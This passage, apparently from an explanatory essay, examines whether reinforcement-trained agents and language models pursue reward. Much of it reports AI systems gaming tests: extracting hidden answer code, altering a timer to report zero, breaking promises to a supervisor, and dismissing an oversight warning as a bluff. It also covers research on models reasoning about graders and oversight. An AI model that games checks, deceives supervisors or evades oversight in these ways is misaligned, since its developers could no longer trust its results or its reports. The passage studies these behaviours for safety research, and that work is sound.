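where r is the reward, π(a) is the probability of the action taken and α sets the size of the steps. Suppose the cup robot plays L and R with equal probability, one parameter controls the log-odds of L, and α is 1. If L pays 1, the probability of L rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and a second payment raises it to 0.71. If L pays 0, nothing changes. The reward only determines how far the parameter moves. The policy has no input for it and need not contain anything that refers to it.

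Reward therefore strengthens different things depending on what the policy was already doing. Someone who walks to a pizza shop may be thinking about friends, the shop and the slice in front of them, and the reward makes these thoughts more likely in similar situations. Turner accepts that if they were instead thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward could strengthen that thought and lead them to pursue reward. But he sees no reason to expect a policy to think about reward early in training. He compares this to expecting a robot that tidies rubbish in a blue room to come to care about blue walls.

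Training selects policies with high reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then policies that pursue reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that have it as their main aim. Vamplew and colleagues similarly write that evolution has a single objective, but animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and social contact, and need not represent reproduction as a goal at all.

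The next step concerns a policy that already cares about something other than reward and understands its own training. A robot that cares about tidying can predict that pressing its reward button would make it press the button more and tidy less. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, just as someone who cares about their family has a reason to avoid an addictive drug. This step assumes that the earlier conclusion holds and that the robot can foresee changes in its own aims. Turner recommends keeping the button out of the robot's reach until it can foresee them.

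Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm converges to the policy with the highest reward. Turner argues that these theorems don't apply to real agents, because they assume that the agent tries everything, including actions that would destroy it.

He concludes that reward will probably be at most a secondary aim of such policies. In September 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient training, such as REINFORCE and PPO. He had already excluded AIXI, which maximises reward by design. His own example also supports him less than it first seems to, because he guesses in a footnote that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

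The selection step is the easiest to challenge, because it holds only if reward and the task coincide almost perfectly during training. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Suppose human graders mark 5 answers in 100 wrongly. A policy that always gives the true answer earns 95 points, while one that predicts the graders earns 100, so training favours the second. This is a good reason to doubt that the policy will aim for truth, but it doesn't show that the policy will aim for reward, because a policy that aimed to please the graders would also earn 100 points.

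### Learned learners, planners and value functions

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that Turner's conclusion can fail even for model-free training, because the trained network may itself be a learning algorithm. Suppose REINFORCE trains a network with no inputs to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. If someone freezes the network's parameters and then swaps the levers, it keeps pulling left. Now suppose a network with memory receives its past rewards as input and trains through many such swaps. Even with its parameters frozen, it adapts to a new swap, pulling the wrong lever perhaps five times before switching. It has learned how likely swaps are and how much evidence justifies switching. Gwern concludes that reward is the target of this inner algorithm, even though REINFORCE is model-free.

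The example shows that such training can produce a policy that responds to reward. Whether the policy pursues reward is harder to say, because the entire task is to pull the paying lever, so doing the task and getting the reward are the same thing. Gwern also notes that the trained network could be replaced in this problem by a much simpler rule, which stays with a lever while its record of payments is good and otherwise switches. This rule doesn't compare possible futures. If it could press the button and happened to do so, it might keep pressing, but it would not seek the button out.

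Planners are a clearer exception because their designers can build the pursuit of reward into them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, simulates possible continuations and favours moves that have a high estimated chance of winning or that it has explored less. In "best-of-n" sampling, a language model writes n answers and a second model, trained to predict human ratings, selects the one it rates highest. The combined system maximises predicted reward among those answers even if the model that writes them does not pursue reward. But a planner can only pursue what its model includes. AlphaGo's model includes only legal moves and finished games, so it cannot consider tampering with the scoreboard.

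Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replies that even an agent that plans with a model need not pursue reward. Many such agents judge plans with a learned value function, which estimates from experience how good a situation is. Suppose the cup robot has only ever received reward for placing cups, and its value function rates correctly placed cups at 1 and everything else at 0. Its model correctly predicts that pressing the sensor would also produce reward. If the robot ranks plans by predicted reward, it gives pressing the sensor a 1, but if it ranks them by its value function, it gives pressing a 0 until it tries it and the value function changes.

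In the discussion of Turner's essay, Byrnes says that after its first few successes an agent might come to want task completion, reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which. An agent that mostly wants to complete the task, and understands how it learns, may deliberately avoid experiences that would teach it to want reward. Jacob Cannell, another commenter, objects that an agent able to predict these changes in what it wants could also predict the extra reward, and would pursue it unless something else stopped it. But an agent can predict reward without ranking plans by it, and the designer or the training process determines whether it uses those predictions to rank plans. Byrnes concludes only that such an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, which is a weaker claim than Turner's.

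### The delusion box

Letting an agent choose what it observes can reveal what it values. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. In each round, the agent can give the box a program that rewrites its next observation. They compare four idealised planners that resemble AIXI but have different aims.

| Agent | What it values | What the box can supply | Does it use the box? |
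|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | A constant reward of 1 | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Those observations | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | A predictable sequence | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Almost nothing new | Not consistently |

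Let P be the probability the reward-seeker assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per round, since the agent gets 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the agent gets the maximum reward of 1 if the box doesn't exist. So the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is 2/3 for an agent that expects to earn 0.5 without the box, and about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9. Ring and Orseau assume that exploration has already made the agent confident enough.

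The goal-seeker receives no reward but has the same problem. Suppose its goal is to see a cup on the correct shelf, and the value of success halves with every step. If faking the sight takes three steps and placing the cup takes ten, the box is worth using whenever P exceeds 2³/2¹⁰, or 1/128. Removing reward therefore doesn't prevent self-deception if the policy's goal still refers only to what it observes.

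The prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker both need to learn about the world, but a constant picture is ideal only for the prediction-seeker, because it is never surprising. The knowledge-seeker values observations it could not have predicted, and a program it wrote itself cannot provide many of them. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, with full proofs only where possible. The agents are also defined to maximise their stated values, so the results don't settle whether training would produce a reward-seeker.

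A deluded reward-seeker can still be good at avoiding threats, even if it is useless for the task its designers had in mind. In a second version, the environment can read and alter the agent's code. The agent can fake its reward while still receiving accurate information about the world, but the faked reward lasts only as long as its code stays intact. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

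*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* explains why a planner might come to value the reward signal even if its designers meant something else. If the designers send a large reward whenever the world is in a satisfactory state, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. In the cup example, the hypothesis that reward depends on correct cups and the hypothesis that it depends on sensor readings predict the same rewards until the robot presses the sensor. Pressing it gives a reward of 1, which supports the second hypothesis. Turner starts from the same ambiguity, but his policies keep the aims that training happened to strengthen, while this idealised agent keeps trying to infer what its reward refers to and has a reason to test its hypotheses.

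*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a different remedy, in which the agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations and then calculates utility from that model. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He can't see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he would avoid anything that stopped him from knowing how they really were. A robot designed this way would gain nothing from a faked picture of a cup, because its model would include both the fake and the empty shelf.

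Hibbard supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof. The proposal also makes the agent less general. A reward arrives through the same channel in every environment, so designers can use it without knowing what the environment contains. A model-based utility function must specify what to look for, such as a cup or a dog, and the agent fails if nothing in its learned model matches. Hibbard accepts that the method cannot work in arbitrary environments, but expects it to work for agents designed to act in the physical world.

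## Evidence on whether trained systems pursue reward

Unlike an idealised planner, a trained policy isn't given an explicit aim by its designer, so researchers have to infer one from its behaviour. But during training, several different aims usually lead to the same actions.

### What a test has to separate

Suppose the cup robot trains with a label on the correct shelf, which is always the left one. The trained robot might have a habit of going left, it might aim to fill the labelled shelf, or it might pursue the payments. Two changes to the set-up help to tell these apart:

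| What guides the robot | In training | The label moves to the right shelf | The robot also learns that a button triggers the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Left shelf | Left shelf | Left shelf |
| Task | Left shelf | Right shelf | Right shelf |
| Reward | Left shelf | Right shelf | Button |

Moving the label shows whether the robot is acting from habit, but not whether it is pursuing the task or the reward, because both goals now lead it to the right shelf. The button can distinguish between these goals, provided the robot knows what the button does. A robot that pursued reward without knowing this would leave the button alone and look as if it cared about the cups.

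### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun and then tested it on levels where the coin had been moved. The agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it could be anywhere the agent could reach.

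The trained agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the skill carries over to the new levels but the goal does not. The coin may have influenced the agents slightly, since they missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

Agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that agents also find coins elsewhere when the coin's position in training varies only within the last fifth of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with a different method learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train on the changed levels, without any information about reward on those levels.

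Langosco and colleagues also asked what the original agents were heading for. Their training method produces a policy and a critic, which is a learned value function. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. A policy that followed its critic would have stopped there, so this one seems to have just learned to move right.

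In other games, agents learned other substitutes for the rewarded goal. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze were later offered a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem 89% of the time. In another maze, agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

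Langosco and colleagues distinguished a misdirected skill from a lost one by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it was heading for some goal or that it was following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, they calculated that the goal explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved.

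The CoinRun agents were therefore competent at crossing levels without pursuing reward or even the coin that earned it. But they scored poorly in the wider class of levels, so they are not examples of general competence without pursuit of reward. They also could not have knowingly pursued reward, because the network's only input was the screen. More varied levels separate the coin from the end of the level, but they would not show whether an agent pursues the coin or the reward, because the reward still arrives exactly when the agent gets the coin.

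### Language models that cheat on tests

Language models are better subjects for a test with a button, because they are trained on text about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Many also hack rewards, getting high scores in ways the designers did not intend.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

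METR was trying to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

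The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believed that Sol was not far more capable than the best existing models, which suggests that the highest figure mostly reflects cheating. The lowest figure may be too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut.

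METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) supports the point about tasks. In its main experiment, 17 models each had one session on each of 38 tasks, and were told to reach a pass mark without any suggestion that they should hack. The models hacked in 105 of the 646 sessions, and every model hacked at least three tasks. The rate was 30.5% on tasks that involved a research pipeline and 2.9% on the rest, and the type of task explained much more of the variation than the choice of model. In about half of the runs where the study traced a hack's origin, the hack began with something the model had come across, such as exposed answer labels.

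These figures are consistent with a general drive for reward, because an agent that pursued reward in every task would still hack only those where it noticed a way to do it.

Task difficulty also affects hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave eight coding models three attempts at each of twenty tasks, and more of the models tended to attempt hacks on tasks at the limit of what the models could solve. Perhaps models hack because they are failing. *Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for an internal signal that a task is going badly. In a Qwen model working on coding problems with contradictory tests, which no honest solution can pass, the signal rose leading up to a hack. On a second benchmark, it was also higher in runs with a hack than in those without, but only five runs contained a hack. Failure is a plausible account of when models hack, but it doesn't rule out the pursuit of reward, because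 a model that pursued reward would also have reason to detect when it was about to miss out on it.

### Turner's argument about reward hacking

In 2025 Turner replied to people who asked whether examples of reward hacking refuted his earlier essay. He argued that the term covers two behaviours. A model games a specification when it finds an unintended solution, for instance by writing the expected answers into a program. It optimises reward when it seeks the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its value or by searching for the input a particular reward model rates highest. His essay was about reward optimisation, and almost everything researchers have observed is specification gaming.

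In training on coding tasks, a model writes code, the code passes or fails some tests, a grader turns the results into a number (the reward), and an algorithm uses that number to adjust the model. A model that tampers with a test intervenes near the start of this process. It gets the reward without doing the task, which looks like the preference in Turner's pizza test. But a model that had learned to aim for passing tests, and was indifferent to the reward, would also tamper with the test.

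Turner also cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards tampering with its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He adds that a model's written reasoning doesn't show whether reward is its final aim, because "To get a higher reward, I should do X" could also describe a step towards something else.

He withdraws his 2022 argument that a policy would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. He had not appreciated that language models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

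One critic accepts that models such as OpenAI's o3 don't seek the reward signal itself, but doubts that this is reassuring. The models seem to aim at "solving the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people want, which could make them unsafe for reasons similar to those that apply to reward-seeking models. The boundary between seeking the signal and solving the task in this sense is also unclear. When a model had to minimise a program's running time, it altered the timer to report zero. One can regard the timer as part of the reward function or as a source of its data, and the model's behaviour doesn't show which description is right.

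Turner's distinction is sound, so we cannot tell what a model aims for by counting its hacks. The distinction leaves open whether models that hack also care about graders more generally. Researchers can test this by changing what a model believes about its grader.

### Reasoning about graders

In a study that OpenAI published in 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined o3's written reasoning during part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They counted cases of "metagaming", in which the model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, it might consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits an answer.

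Metagaming became more common in tests of both capability and alignment. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives matter more than the length of reasoning. In another test, researchers told the model that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and it reasoned more and more about being evaluated over the course of training. There was no such increase when they said that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

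A model can reason about a grader without obeying it. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments during this period. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its answers to a survey, it reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* pairs an instruction to give one kind of number with a hint that another kind earns reward. o3 followed the hint more often later in its training. It did so under different names for the reward field, and even when it had to decode the hint from an obscure programming language. Telling it that exploiting the hint would be misaligned did not eliminate the behaviour. These results make simple confusion a less likely explanation, but a model may also treat such a conspicuous hint as the intended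 task.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) train a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that describe what its grader rewards. This lets them avoid stating the conflict in the prompt. The documents never show a model acting on this information, so the trained model cannot simply copy the behaviour from them.

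Teaching a model only that its grader prefers double quotation marks in code would give an ambiguous result, because a model that starts using them may have inferred that users like them too. So the researchers train two copies. One learns that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and the other learns the reverse. If the first copy uses more double quotes than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

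With R for the rate of double quotes in each copy, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers double) − logit R(users prefer double),

where logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Logits help because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move in percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from the same stage of training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law over three harmless features of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader's side grew during training. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more suggestible.

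A further experiment had higher stakes. To finish a coding task, the model needed a supervisor's permission, and to get it the model had to promise never to use the tool that the task required. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model made the promise and broke it, with Δ calculated from the rounded rates:

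| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading the documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, so the documents did not create its dishonesty. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result.

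The method is also relevant to Turner's distinction. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by changing the test files. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Coding style has nothing to do with changing test files, so the models had apparently learned more than how to change them. Specification gaming is different from concern with graders, but training that produced the gaming also increased the concern.

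*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) likewise finds that training can make a model's behaviour depend more on whether it believes it is under oversight, even when the training does not reward this. Some evidence also comes from the internals of other models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of graders changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

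### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning towards graders.

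A more serious difficulty is that the o3 checkpoints' written reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's. In four of the coding tests, it hardly ever mentioned what users or leadership wanted. Late checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often than early ones. A model that recalls only the grader's preference isn't knowingly choosing the grader over the user. In one published transcript from the promise experiment, the model recalls both preferences and sides with the grader, but the researchers chose that transcript as an illustration. They examined several other explanations for the trend, including better recall, and found none sufficient.

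The simpler method, stating the conflict in the prompt, gave a different result. Both the early and the late checkpoint favoured the grader, but the late one's preference was no stronger overall. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to metagaming, since a model that suspects a test may respond to what it thinks the tester wants. With GPT-5.5, a later model, adding one line that hinted at a hidden task turned a clear preference for the grader into a slight preference against it.

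This explanation is plausible, but the argument for preferring the documents is partly circular. Both methods can recover a preference that researchers have planted. The researchers say they trust the documents partly because the documents produce the expected increase during training, but the experiment was meant to establish that increase. The result also comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and from versions of o3 without safety training.

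### What current tests cannot distinguish

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This is broader than pursuing reward for its own sake, because their measure deliberately treats different motives for seeking reward alike. For example, one cup robot might press the button because it wants the payment, and another because engineers retrain robots with low payments and it wants to keep its present aims.

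A third possibility is that the model misjudges what people want. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes models that reason their way to the conclusion that the developers really wanted the forbidden action. Such a model would hack its tests in a confused attempt to do as it was told.

In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argues that such open hacking suggests the model simply wants reward, because a model with a hidden long-term aim would avoid revealing its misalignment. The reply is that a model without safety training has had little reason to expect bad consequences from misbehaving. The discussion also includes the verdict that "we can't tell what it is". Asking the model doesn't help, because almost any question about reward makes it reason at length about what the questioner hopes to hear.

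These explanations predict different behavior when nobody is grading. A model that values approval for its own sake would have nothing to aim for, one that was protecting another aim could pursue that aim, and one that cared about the task would carry on as before. To observe the difference, researchers would have to convince the model that nobody was grading it. That may be hard. When the late o3 checkpoint was warned in the toy environment that people would review its reasoning whenever it exploited the hint, it decided in some runs that the warning was a bluff and exploited the hint anyway.
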